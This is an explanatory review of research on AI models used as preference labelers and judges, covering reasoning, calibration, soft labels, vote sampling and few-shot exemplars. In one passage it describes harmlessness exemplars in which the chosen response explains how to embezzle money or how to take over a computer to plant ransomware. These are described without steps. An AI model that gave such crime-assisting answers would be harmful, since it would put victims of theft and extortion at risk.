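Reasoning made the verdict worse in an example about a medical question on testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The labeler chose the right response without reasoning and the wrong one with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that widens the scope of the evaluation and brings in irrelevant considerations. But here the labeler seems to have believed that the wrong option was correct and marked down the response that disagreed. Its verdict without reasoning wasn't well founded either, because it favored the right response for being more detailed and settling on a single answer.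 Reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, and a model that reasons from a confident false belief will reach the wrong verdict more consistently than one that is half guessing.

One of their results shows that reasoning turns correct verdicts into incorrect ones often enough to matter. They trained a small network called RACER to decide, for each pair of responses, whether the labeler should reason. They tested it with two 8B models, Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Always using the reasoning model gave 79.9% accuracy and took 4.1 times as many tokens as never using it. Choosing case by case gave 80.9% accuracy and took 2.9 times as many tokens, and it could be more accurate than constant reasoning only if reasoning made some correct verdicts incorrect.

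The labelers could not decide which pairs needed reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models whether they needed to reason about a pair, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time.

### Does the gain shrink as models grow?

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning helped larger labelers most. Recent tests by Zhang and colleagues appear to conflict with this. Reasoning helped their smallest model most, adding 8 points for the 1.7B model, 5 for the 4B and 6 for the 8B.

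The reversal occurs partly because a labeler that is right 80% of the time can't gain more than 20 percentage points. The share of errors that reasoning removed is a more informative measure.

| Labeler | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, Jayarao and colleagues | 51.9% | 62.0% | 21% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, same study | 67.6% | 77.9% | 32% |
| Qwen3 4B, same study | 79.1% | 89.7% | 51% |
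| Qwen3 1.7B, Zhang and colleagues | 70.0% | 78.4% | 28% |
| Qwen3 4B, same study | 82.0% | 86.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B, same study | 82.2% | 87.9% | 32% |

By this measure, the benefit grew with model size in the first study and stayed roughly level in the second.

The category results in the first study suggest how to reconcile the older and newer findings. Reasoning helps a labeler only if it still makes mistakes and can reason well enough to catch them. Across the three models, the gain from reasoning grew with size on hard chat and shrank with size on ordinary chat. On hard chat, the 0.6B model reasoned too poorly to catch its mistakes and gained 2 points, while the 4B model gained 19. On ordinary chat, the 0.6B model gained 19 points, while the 4B model gained 1 because it had almost no mistakes left to correct.

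In 2022, only the largest models could write explanations good enough to be useful. Much smaller models have since gained that ability through reasoning training, so the benefit of reasoning is now more often limited by how many mistakes it can fix. This is an interpretation, because none of these studies ran the 2022 test on a modern model family both with and without reasoning. The two recent comparisons also stop at 4B and 8B parameters, far smaller than the strongest labelers in use.

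*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included much larger models, but measured consistency instead of accuracy. Thirteen labelers compared every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. In an easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In a hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were similar in quality. The labelers normally explained themselves before giving a verdict, and in a second run they gave only the verdict.

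On the easy pairs, removing the explanation made ten of the 13 labelers less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest decline, with the share of pairs on which its verdict changed after a swap rising from 22% to 36%. On the hard pairs, seven labelers became less consistent and six became more consistent, although several of the changes were tiny. The share of changed verdicts rose from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and fell from 47% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3.

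Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker labelers need to explain their reasoning before the verdict and that the best ones don't. The data only partly support this. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models in the test, improved from 50% to 42% when it stopped explaining, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Some of the strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reason internally before they write anything, so removing the written explanation probably left most of their reasoning in place.

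Consistency is an imperfect measure of label quality. These labelers could declare a tie, and one that always did so would be perfectly consistent but useless. Still, across the 13 models, the less consistent labelers tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2 questions.

Explanations can make verdicts less stable, possibly because a labeler comparing two similarly good answers focuses on a different detail each time it writes one. Feng and colleagues found some support for this. When a labeler wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to all the pairs, inconsistency on the hard set fell by 16%. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also improved consistency, but only slightly.

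### When reasoning misleads the labeler

If a labeler writes a fluent but wrong explanation, its verdict will probably agree with that explanation. A labeler may also have to read reasoning it didn't write, because many models now include their reasoning with their responses.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests how seeing a model's reasoning affects labelers' judgments of its answers. Ten models judged whether Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions and maths problems were correct, first from the answer alone and then with Qwen3-8B's reasoning as well. The table shows how often three of the judges were right.

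| Judge | Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 33% | 59% → 45% | 75% → 95% |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 74% | 79% → 78% | 91% → 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% → 84% | 85% → 78% | 66% → 70% |

On Natural Questions, only 23% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of them when shown the answers alone and 88% when also shown the reasoning. In one case, the weaker judges accepted an answer that named the wrong woman as the one in a Green Day video. The answering model had put the song on the wrong album and built a plausible explanation from that mistake.

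Qwen3-8B's improvement on school maths is illusory in the same way. When shown the reasoning, it accepted 99% of the answers. Since 94% of the answers were correct, a judge that accepted every one would have scored 94%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning as evidence. On Natural Questions it became much stricter, accepting 19% of the answers instead of 43%, and its accuracy rose. But on HotpotQA it became too strict, and the correct answers it rejected rose from 6% to 22% of all answers. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, supplied the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

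Tu and colleagues then altered the reasoning to find out what the judges were responding to. Inserting true but irrelevant statements, which broke up the flow, made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false statements had a stronger effect. Judges should penalize false statements, but irrelevant true ones don't affect whether the answer is correct, so the judges were partly grading how smoothly the reasoning read.

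These judges looked at one answer at a time. In a preference pair, both responses might include persuasive reasoning, and the effects could partly cancel out. The danger is greatest when only one response includes its reasoning, or when one policy reasons much more fluently than the other. A developer using a small labeler has good reason to remove the policy's reasoning from the prompt and let the labeler do its own.

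### Do the gains carry over to human preferences?

Most of the large gains from reasoning come from benchmarks where one response is correct. Even RewardBench's hard chat pairs come partly from LLMBar, which Feng and colleagues describe as including pairs of a correct response and an appealing but wrong one. Choosing the correct response in those pairs requires careful checking rather than knowledge of anyone's taste.

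Some shrinkage is inevitable when the labels come from people, because annotators make mistakes too. Suppose that two annotators agree on a share A of the pairs and that their errors are independent. Then each extra point of true accuracy in the labeler raises its measured agreement by only

$$\sqrt{2A-1}$$

points. On the very sure summary pairs, where A is perhaps 80%, this is 0.77. On the Anthropic dialogues, where researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, it is 0.51. A labeler that became 10 points more accurate would therefore gain about 8 points of agreement on the summaries and 5 on the dialogues.

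Lee and colleagues measured gains of at most 1.4 and 1.3 points, so noise in the labels can't explain why the gains were so small. The labeler also had room to improve, since the small reward model trained on human labels scored about seven points higher on helpfulness. Either PaLM 2's reasoning was too weak to help much, or reasoning helps less with predicting what people prefer. Their data can't distinguish these explanations, because the model wasn't trained to reason.

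*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models against human labels. The models compared two responses to a question about an image, on one criterion at a time. Nine doctoral students in computer science supplied the labels, three for each comparison, and the researchers kept only the comparisons on which no two annotators picked opposite winners. Half of the test covers open-ended tasks such as captions and conversation, and the other half covers maths, science, coding and puzzles. In the second half, the two responses were either both correct or both incorrect, so the labelers had to compare the quality of the reasoning.

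The table shows the percentage of human labels that each of four OpenAI models matched. Three of the models are trained to reason. The fourth, GPT-4o, is not, but it wrote a justification because the prompt asked for one.

| Labeler | Open-ended, all criteria | Open-ended, expressiveness | Open-ended, factuality | Maths, science, coding and puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 76 | 66 | 70 |
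| o4-mini | 70 | 69 | 66 | 81 |
| o3 | 69 | 63 | 73 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 59 | 76 | 77 |

On open-ended tasks, the reasoning models had no overall advantage. GPT-5 and o3 were better at spotting invented details but worse at predicting which response people would find more expressive. On the technical tasks, all three reasoning models were well ahead. Those tasks used human judgments about matters such as logic and efficiency, which could not be settled by checking the final answer, so the gains from reasoning seem to extend to human preferences when the subject is technical.

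This is weaker evidence than a comparison of one model in two modes, because GPT-4o differs from the other models in more than its training in reasoning. The selection of pairs also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues discarded every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all preferred the same response, which would have removed many pairs that were easy for GPT-4o. This makes its lead on expressiveness more striking, although that lead is based on only about 190 labels.

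Xiong and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about maths and charts. This comparison is cleaner because the models all started from the same one. The training rewarded correct answers, and all three became better at solving problems but not at judging other models' reasoning. They were also worse than the original model at noticing when one response was better on one criterion and the other response was better on another.

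## What does reasoning do to the labeler's confidence?

Once the labeler's explanation has named a winner, the probability it assigns to each response is usually near 0 or 1, so the soft label no longer shows whether the pair was a close call. Label agreement doesn't measure confidence, so it can rise even when this information is lost.

In a hypothetical example, a labeler compares two pairs of summaries. The summaries in the first pair are about equally good, and if the labeler wrote many explanations, 60% of them would favor summary A. In the second pair, A is clearly better, and 95% would favor it. If the labeler always assigns 99% probability to the summary its explanation favors, a single explanation will most likely produce a label of 0.99 for A in both pairs. Training on those labels pushes a reward model to score A 4.6 points higher in each pair, whereas labels of 0.60 and 0.95 would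 push it toward gaps of 0.4 and 2.9.

The labeler's doubt now shows up only in which explanation it happens to write. Its overall probability is an average over every explanation r that it might have written:

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

For the close pair, this is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. A single explanation gives either 0.99 or 0.01.

Averaging the labels from the two orders preserves a little of the lost information, because a pair gets a label near one half when the two verdicts conflict. For PaLM 2 Large, roughly 18% of summary pairs would have received such a label, and the rest would have received labels near 0 or 1.

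One result from Lee and colleagues may reflect this loss. Their labels with reasoning and a detailed preamble agreed with people slightly more often than labels from the plainest prompt. But the reward model trained on the reasoned labels matched 74.2% of held-out human verdicts, while the one trained on the plain labels matched 77.9%. The preambles also differed, so reasoning may not be the cause. Human evaluators still preferred the policy trained on the reasoned labels.

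### Anthropic's remedy in 2022

Bai and colleagues used an AI labeler to train an assistant to be harmless. Without reasoning, the labeler was reasonably well calibrated on their test questions, meaning that when it gave a response a 70% chance of being the better one, it was right about 70% of the time. Training on these probabilities as soft labels produced much better results than training on hard labels, which record only 0 or 1. With reasoning, the probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and the policy trained on them gave more extreme responses.

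They responded by clamping the labels, moving any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end. A range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. They gave no figures for these comparisons and described the improvements as qualitative. The labeler that reasoned was also a different model, already trained with human feedback to be helpful, so reasoning may not have caused all of the overconfidence.

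Clamping stops the reward model from learning a huge gap from every pair, but it does not restore the lost information. In the invented example, the close pair and the clear pair would both get a label of 0.60.

Log loss gives a sense of how much that matters. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the label gave to the response the annotator picked, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The table shows the average log loss for a labeler that matches the annotator on 78% of pairs and is equally confident in every pick.

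| Confidence in the pick | Average log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.02 |
| 80% | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

At 99% confidence, this labeler scores worse than one that assigns 50% to every pair. The best fixed confidence equals the labeler's accuracy, and 60% scores better than 80% only if the labeler is right on less than about 71% of pairs. Its accuracy may well have been that low on Anthropic's training data, because Bai and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the same model, so many pairs were probably close in quality.

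The narrow range may also have helped by keeping harmlessness from dominating the reward. Bai and colleagues' reward model learned from about 183,000 AI labels on harmlessness and 135,000 human labels on helpfulness. People disagree about helpfulness, which keeps the learned score gaps moderate, whereas near-certain AI labels would have produced large gaps for harmlessness. They did find that too much training made policies overly harsh, or prone to telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", but they did not test whether clamping helped for this reason.

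### The average score against the most likely score

A labeler can also rate each response separately, and the response with the higher rating wins. Suppose it gives response A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and response B a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The responses tie if we compare their most likely ratings, which are both 8, but A wins if we compare their mean ratings, which are 8.4 and 7.6.

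Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* and found that the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. The cases share models and test data, so they aren't independent, but such a lopsided result is probably not due to luck. Lee and colleagues had also used the mean when they asked a labeler to rate single responses from 1 to 10.

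The mean is useful only if the probabilities are spread over several ratings, and Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrows the spread. If the labeler in the example is almost certain of an 8 for both responses after reasoning, the means are almost equal too. When Wang and colleagues scored responses by the mean, labelers did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Removing reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%.

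This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large gains that Jayarao and colleagues measured for small Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. Those models compared two responses side by side and gave a plain choice, so they had no spread of ratings to lose. Their training in reasoning probably also made their explanations more useful than Llama's. Wang and colleagues found that small models still needed reasoning when asked to rank the responses directly. A developer using a small conventional model could therefore reasonably either have it rate each response separately without reasoning and take the probability-weighted average of the ratings, or have it compare the responses directly with reasoning.

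### Does it help to sample several explanations?

If the labeler's uncertainty shows up as variation in the explanations it writes, a natural way to recover it is to sample several explanations and average the verdicts, a method called self-consistency. Bai and colleagues averaged the probabilities after five explanations and found a small further gain in accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that self-consistency lowered accuracy on summaries.

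| Explanations per order | Temperature | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Temperature controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token. At 0 it never does, so it always writes the same explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures produced worse explanations, although they found no common pattern in those they read.

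Averaging four explanations gave results within 0.4 points of averaging 16. If the only errors had been random slips in individual explanations, the extra samples should have cancelled more of them. On some pairs, most of the sampled explanations must have favored the response that the annotator rejected, so averaging more of them can't correct the label.

The two studies may not conflict. Lee and colleagues compared averaging over 16 sampled explanations with using one written at temperature 0, but report no result for a single explanation at the higher temperatures. Averaging might have improved on a single sampled explanation and still done worse than the one at temperature 0. Because label agreement doesn't measure confidence, their test also can't show whether averaging made the soft labels better or worse for training.

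Newer labelers trained to reason generally benefit from sampling. *MR. Judge* (2025) trained models to compare answers to questions about images, and a majority vote over several verdicts improved their accuracy at a temperature of 0.9, a temperature at which PaLM 2 would have lost about five points. In *DeepCritic* (2025), a vote over eight critiques of mathematical solutions improved every model tested. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for reasoning they sampled, so they normally work by sampling. Qwen3's developers, for example, recommend a temperature of 0.6 in reasoning mode.

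Majority voting gives the wrong label when most of the samples share a mistake. *RTLC* (2026) tested a way around this on JudgeBench. The labeler produced ten verdicts with reasoning, then read all ten and gave a final verdict at temperature 0. The final verdict differed from the majority vote on 24 items and was right on 18 of them, a net gain of 12 items. This gain depends on the labeler recognizing a good argument that most of its own attempts missed.

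Repeated verdicts are much less useful without reasoning. When Jayarao and colleagues tried voting with reasoning mode off, it tripled the computation and raised average accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. A labeler that answers immediately has the same probabilities every time, so a developer can read them in one pass.

### Turning votes into a soft label

A plain majority vote ignores the margin, so a 5–4 result counts the same as 9–0. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) tested a way to use the margin on three reasoning models. They counted votes for A, B and a tie instead of using the token probabilities, which were sharply peaked once the reasoning was written. They then used a small set of labeled pairs, typically 50 to 100, to learn how large a margin should count as a preference.

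The table shows accuracy in percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four samples and then with 12. People supplied the labels for the two translation tasks. The labels for the other tasks come from RewardBench 2, where two acceptable responses, or two unacceptable ones, count as a tie.

| Task | Majority vote | Calibrated votes |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 44.2 → 46.7 | 51.0 → 51.6 |
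| Chinese–English translation | 51.5 → 53.9 | 58.3 → 60.7 |
| Factuality | 45.0 → 42.4 | 53.6 → 56.6 |
| Instruction following | 55.6 → 53.0 | 57.2 → 60.5 |
| Maths | 65.8 → 63.5 | 70.9 → 72.3 |
| Safety | 65.0 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 72.3 |

Extra samples improved the majority vote on the tasks with human labels and made it worse on the others. The two remaining models also got worse in every RewardBench 2 category. This is weaker evidence against voting than it appears, because the calibrated method always favors the response with more votes. Its whole advantage comes from deciding better when to declare a tie, so both methods pick the same winner if the labeler has to choose A or B.

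The formula is still useful for making soft labels. Leaving ties aside, it gives

$$P(A) = \frac{(n_A+1)^{\beta}}{(n_A+1)^{\beta}+(n_B+1)^{\beta}}$$

where n_A and n_B are the votes and β is learned from the labeled pairs. If β is 1, a 5–4 vote becomes 0.55 and a 9–0 vote becomes 0.91. If unanimous votes turn out to be wrong more often than that, the fit should produce a smaller β. At 0.5, the same votes become 0.52 and 0.76. Unlike clamping, this reduces overconfidence while keeping close calls separate from clear ones.

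On the Chinese–English task, Dadkhahi and colleagues compared the calibrated labeler with eight human raters, testing each against the majority vote of the other people. The labeler beat four raters with two samples and seven with 12, and more samples added little. They tested the votes only as evaluations, not as data for training a policy. Wang and colleagues tested neither sampling many explanations nor training on AI feedback.

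### Can the labeler report its own doubt?

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from an AI labeler: average repeated verdicts, read the token probabilities, or ask for a number. When reasoning has made the token probabilities useless, asking for a number takes less compute than averaging verdicts. But Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that labelers' confidence was well above their accuracy. Dadkhahi and colleagues also asked their model for its confidence, which was almost always high.

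Letting the labeler declare a tie is an unreliable substitute. On pairs of translations that people had rated as equal, Qwen3-next-80b declared a tie in only 5% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash declared one in 12% to 38%, depending on which of three similar prompts it received.

It may be more useful to ask how other people would vote. A label of 0.7 can mean that the labeler has a 70% chance of being right, or that 70% of people would prefer A. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out that the two can differ. If 60% of annotators prefer A, a labeler that is certain the majority will choose A is perfectly calibrated about the majority but misses the disagreement.

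In one study, models predicted the share of annotators who would give a particular label, on tasks that included preferences between chatbot responses. Asking for the share directly predicted the split better than sampling ten verdicts in more than 90% of 120 settings. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority's choice. So the better method depends on whether the developer wants to know the majority's choice or the size of the disagreement.

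On items that people disagreed about, chain-of-thought improved conventional models' predictions in 70% of settings, but models trained to reason beat their conventional counterparts in only 18%. Ni and colleagues read 40 hate-speech and emotion examples on which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the conventional model took account of people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with a single right answer may encourage that assumption.

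On the contested chatbot pairs, predictions missed the true share by an average of 27 points without reasoning, 20 with chain-of-thought and 24 for the models trained to reason. All three did worse than always predicting an even split, which would have missed by at most 17 points because the researchers had selected pairs on which at least a third of annotators were in the minority. Small models fine-tuned on human labels missed by only 9 to 11, but they seem to have done so by predicting a fairly even split on every pair. On a random sample of pairs, their predicted disagreement had almost no correlation with the real disagreement.

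*Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training labelers to match the whole distribution of human judgments. This requires several human judgments per item, which most preference datasets don't have.

### When hard labels do better

Soft labels are useful only if their probabilities are informative. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), small models compared pairs of summaries, and rankings built from their plain choices were often as good as or better than rankings built from their probabilities. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the average correlation with human judgments was 0.36 for plain choices and 0.33 for probabilities. The paper attributes this to inconsistent probabilities. For example, if a model gives A 70% over B and B 70% over C, the standard ranking formula implies 84% for A over C. If the model answers 55% instead, its probabilities are inconsistent even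 though it picked the right winner.

Hard labels can also work better than soft ones when each item has a definite answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained models to judge individual steps in mathematical solutions, with labels based on eight attempts to complete the solution from each step. Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the full 3 million examples, but hard labels did much better after filtering left 1.5 million cleaner ones. A step is either correct or not, and these soft labels partly reflect how often the model completing the solution made mistakes. When readers choose between two decent summaries, however, a 60–40 split may be the right answer.

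## Do worked examples in the prompt help?

Besides asking a labeler to reason, a developer can show it a few pairs that someone has already judged. Lee and colleagues chose such exemplars by hand for quality and range of topics, and put them before the new pair. The table shows PaLM 2 Large's label agreement in percent for each number of exemplars, without chain-of-thought.

| Task and preamble | None | 1 | 2 | 8 |
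|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, short | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.7 | – |
| Summaries, detailed | 77.4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 69.8 |
| Helpfulness, short | 67.8 | 67.1 | 66.8 | – |
| Helpfulness, detailed | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | – |
| Harmlessness, short | 69.4 | 71.7 | 72.1 | – |
| Harmlessness, detailed | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | – |

Exemplars helped only with harmlessness, where using two added 2.7 points with the short preamble and 1.5 with the detailed one. Adding exemplars never improved results on summaries or helpfulness. Most of the losses could be due to chance, but the 2.7-point gain and the 7.6-point loss with eight exemplars are too large to be chance.

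The length of the prompt may explain that loss. Lee and colleagues checked that every prompt fitted into the labeler's context window, which they had set at 4,096 tokens, so the labeler saw all of the text. But a typical post with its two summaries has about 300 words, or perhaps 400 tokens. Eight exemplars of that length, plus about 830 tokens for the instructions and the new pair, would nearly have filled the window, and a 2023 model may have handled so much text poorly. The exemplars could also have biased the labeler towards answering "1" or "2", but this probably doesn't explain such a large fall, because a constant bias cancels out when the two orders are averaged.

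### Were the exemplars bad, or just unnecessary?

Lee and colleagues repeated the one-exemplar test on summaries ten times with the short preamble, drawing a different exemplar at random each time, to check whether a poor choice of exemplar explained the result. The best of the ten runs reached 76.1%, the same as with no exemplar. If a random exemplar were as likely to help as to hurt, the chance of seeing no improvement in ten runs would be about one in a thousand. However, the runs shared one set of pairs and one baseline, so a lucky baseline would have made all ten look bad. The check also covers only one-exemplar prompts on one task, and it can't show whether a better set of eight would have avoided the large drop.

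Lee and colleagues suggest that the labeler already understood summarization and helpfulness well enough, which would make exemplars useless or distracting. This is plausible if it means that the labeler could interpret the task in the prompt. The labeler was a poorer guide to the annotators' tastes than the small reward model, but that model was trained on more than 40,000 human helpfulness labels. The verdict in an exemplar is a single choice between two responses, and one or two such choices reveal very little about what a crowd of annotators likes.

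Exemplars matter more for a model that can't infer the task from the rest of the prompt. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used them throughout their 2022 method. Their labeler without chain-of-thought was a pretrained model, trained only to continue text, and they showed it several completed labeling questions, each with its own principle. In an earlier stage, a model criticized and then revised its own responses. It sometimes wrote a criticism instead of a revision, so they added examples to prevent this. They did not report label agreement with and without exemplars, so their method is not evidence that exemplars make an instruction-tuned labeler more accurate.

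*Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of whether labelers favor their own responses, follows the same division, giving examples to pretrained models but usually not to models trained to follow instructions. When three instruction-trained models were given examples, the rate at which each preferred its own responses changed by at most four points across six comparisons. More individual verdicts could have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate.

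### Why harmlessness may be different

The harmlessness prompt, which asked for the more harmful response, was confusing because its last line was "Preferred Response=". A labeler that went by the last line would name the safer response, which Lee and colleagues would then count as a vote for the other one. (The backwards question may come from the data, because Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response too.)

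A labeler can tell from the two exemplars that "preferred" means "more harmful" here. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the preferred response explains how. In the other, a user wants to put ransomware on someone's computer. The preferred response suggests taking control of the machine with remote-access software, while the other response mostly describes ransomware and how to protect against it.

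Only a little confusion would be needed to explain the whole gain. Suppose that the labeler agrees with people on 72.1% of pairs when it reads the question correctly, and that without exemplars it reads the question backwards on a share m of pairs. Its agreement is then

$$0.721(1-m) + 0.279m$$

which equals the observed 69.4% when m is about 6%.

This is a hypothesis, and the exemplars may instead have taught the labeler a standard, such as that explaining a crime is worse than dodging the question. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that two exemplars could do this. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, they gave 13 safety judges new written definitions of what counts as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when the definitions called for changing more than 15%. If written definitions have this little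 effect, two exemplars probably didn't change what PaLM 2 treated as harmful. However, the judges were newer models rating single requests, and the test used definitions rather than exemplars.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) reports a contrary result. Eight examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 75.9% to 80.0%, the model's largest gain in any category. The question in the paper's template is which response better meets the criterion, so the examples weren't clarifying a backwards question. But the other model tested, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, fell from 68.9% to 58.7% on the same pairs.

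A direct test would ask PaLM 2, or any similar labeler, for the *less* harmful response and change the prompt's ending to match. If the cause was confusion over whether to pick the more or less harmful response, agreement without exemplars should rise to about 72%, and exemplars should add almost nothing. Another test would use only exemplars in which one response is obviously dangerous. These show which response to pick but teach hardly anything about how to judge harm in less obvious cases. If they produce the full gain, the gain didn't depend on teaching the labeler a standard for harm.

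### Exemplars that include reasoning

In Lee and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompts, each exemplar contained a written rationale and a verdict. Adding two such exemplars lowered agreement by 1.2 points on summaries, 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness. Harmlessness was the only task where exemplars had helped in prompts without chain-of-thought.

These exemplars also set the format of the labeler's reasoning, which was free-form without one. The exemplar for summaries scored the first summary on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a sentence on each, and then did the same for the second. The prompt ended with the start of an evaluation of the new pair's first summary, for the labeler to continue in the same format.

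Lee and colleagues print the labeler's rationales for one pair of summaries, with and without an exemplar in the prompt. The post is by someone in a long-distance relationship who worries that their girlfriend, who hasn't started college yet, will meet someone else there. Summary 1 attributes the worry to a "lack of college graduation", while Summary 2 correctly says that she hasn't begun college. Without an exemplar, the labeler wrote a short paragraph favoring Summary 2 and falsely claimed that Summary 1 says the girlfriend has graduated. With an exemplar, it gave Summary 1 scores of 7, 8, 7 and 7 and Summary 2 four 9s. It made no false claim about Summary 1, and its only criticism about the facts was that Summary 1 doesn't mention that she hasn't begun college.

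The rationale written with the exemplar is more careful, but both rationales favor the same summary. The more careful one also looks partly copied. In the exemplar, the first summary gets a 7 for coherence, with the comment "generally understandable", and a 7 for overall quality. The labeler gave the new first summary the same two scores and used the same phrase. We can't tell from one case how often this happened, but scores that drift towards the exemplar's would carry less information about the new pair. The format also has the labeler finish rating one summary before writing anything about the other, and whole-number ratings can easily miss a small difference that a direct comparison would catch.

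### More consistent, but not more accurate

Worked examples can make a labeler more consistent without making it agree with people more often. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), adding examples raised the share of pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict regardless of which response came first from 65.0% to 77.5%, and Claude-v1's share from 23.8% to 63.7%. GPT-4's agreement with human votes stayed about the same. Lee and colleagues already averaged over both response orders, so their labeler had less to gain from this added consistency.

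In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to 128 examples. GPT-4o rated answers to school maths problems, and its ratings varied less between runs as the number of examples grew. Examples with only questions and answers, without evaluations, barely improved consistency. A model, not people, wrote the evaluations used as examples, so the prompt contained no new information about human judgment. GPT-4o itself also judged the quality of the resulting evaluations, and it preferred the ones written with many examples.

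van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, did use human labels. On 29 tasks, most of which ask for a rating or category, they gave three models one example of each possible label, always a case on which the human evaluators had agreed. Average agreement rose by 0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.14% for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4% for Llama 3 70B.

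The effect varied widely between tasks. Claude's agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, while Llama's agreement on their factual consistency fell from 68.8% to 36.6%. Much of the disagreement came from how the models used the rating scales. Van den Burg and colleagues also learned a simple mapping from each model's ratings to people's ratings, using at most 100 labeled cases per task, and this alone brought Claude to 79.7% on fluency.

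A model choosing between two responses has no scale to misuse, and the translation made no difference on the one set of response pairs, which came from LLMBar. Worked examples lowered agreement on that set for all three models, from 85.1% to 84.7% for Claude, from 77.2% to 71.8% for Mixtral and from 86.5% to 81.1% for Llama. LLMBar's natural set has only 100 pairs, so even the largest drop is about five verdicts.

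Worked examples can make weak labelers much less accurate. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports that with eight examples in the prompt, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's overall accuracy on RewardBench fell from 57.9% to 50.7%, which is no better than guessing. On ordinary chat, it fell from 83% to 43%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of the same size, gained 2.6 points overall. The paper also tested using up to 130 examples to adjust the models' internal activations, without lengthening the prompt. This raised LLaVA to 68.8% and Qwen to 77.2%. The examples evidently contained useful information that did not improve LLaVA's accuracy when they were in the prompt, although the comparison is uneven because the activation method used many more examples.

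### Examples from the person whose judgment matters

The closest recent counterpart to Lee and colleagues' test is *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same Anthropic dialogues with new human labels. Its 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgments, choosing response A, response B or neither. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then predicted each annotator's choices from examples of that person's earlier choices. Guessing would score 33%. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the models and over several kinds of example.

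| Exemplars | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 45.2 | 44.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| Helpfulness | 49.6 | 49.1 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 |

One example was no better than none, perhaps because a single example can show only one of the possible answers. The gains from adding more examples had leveled off by four.

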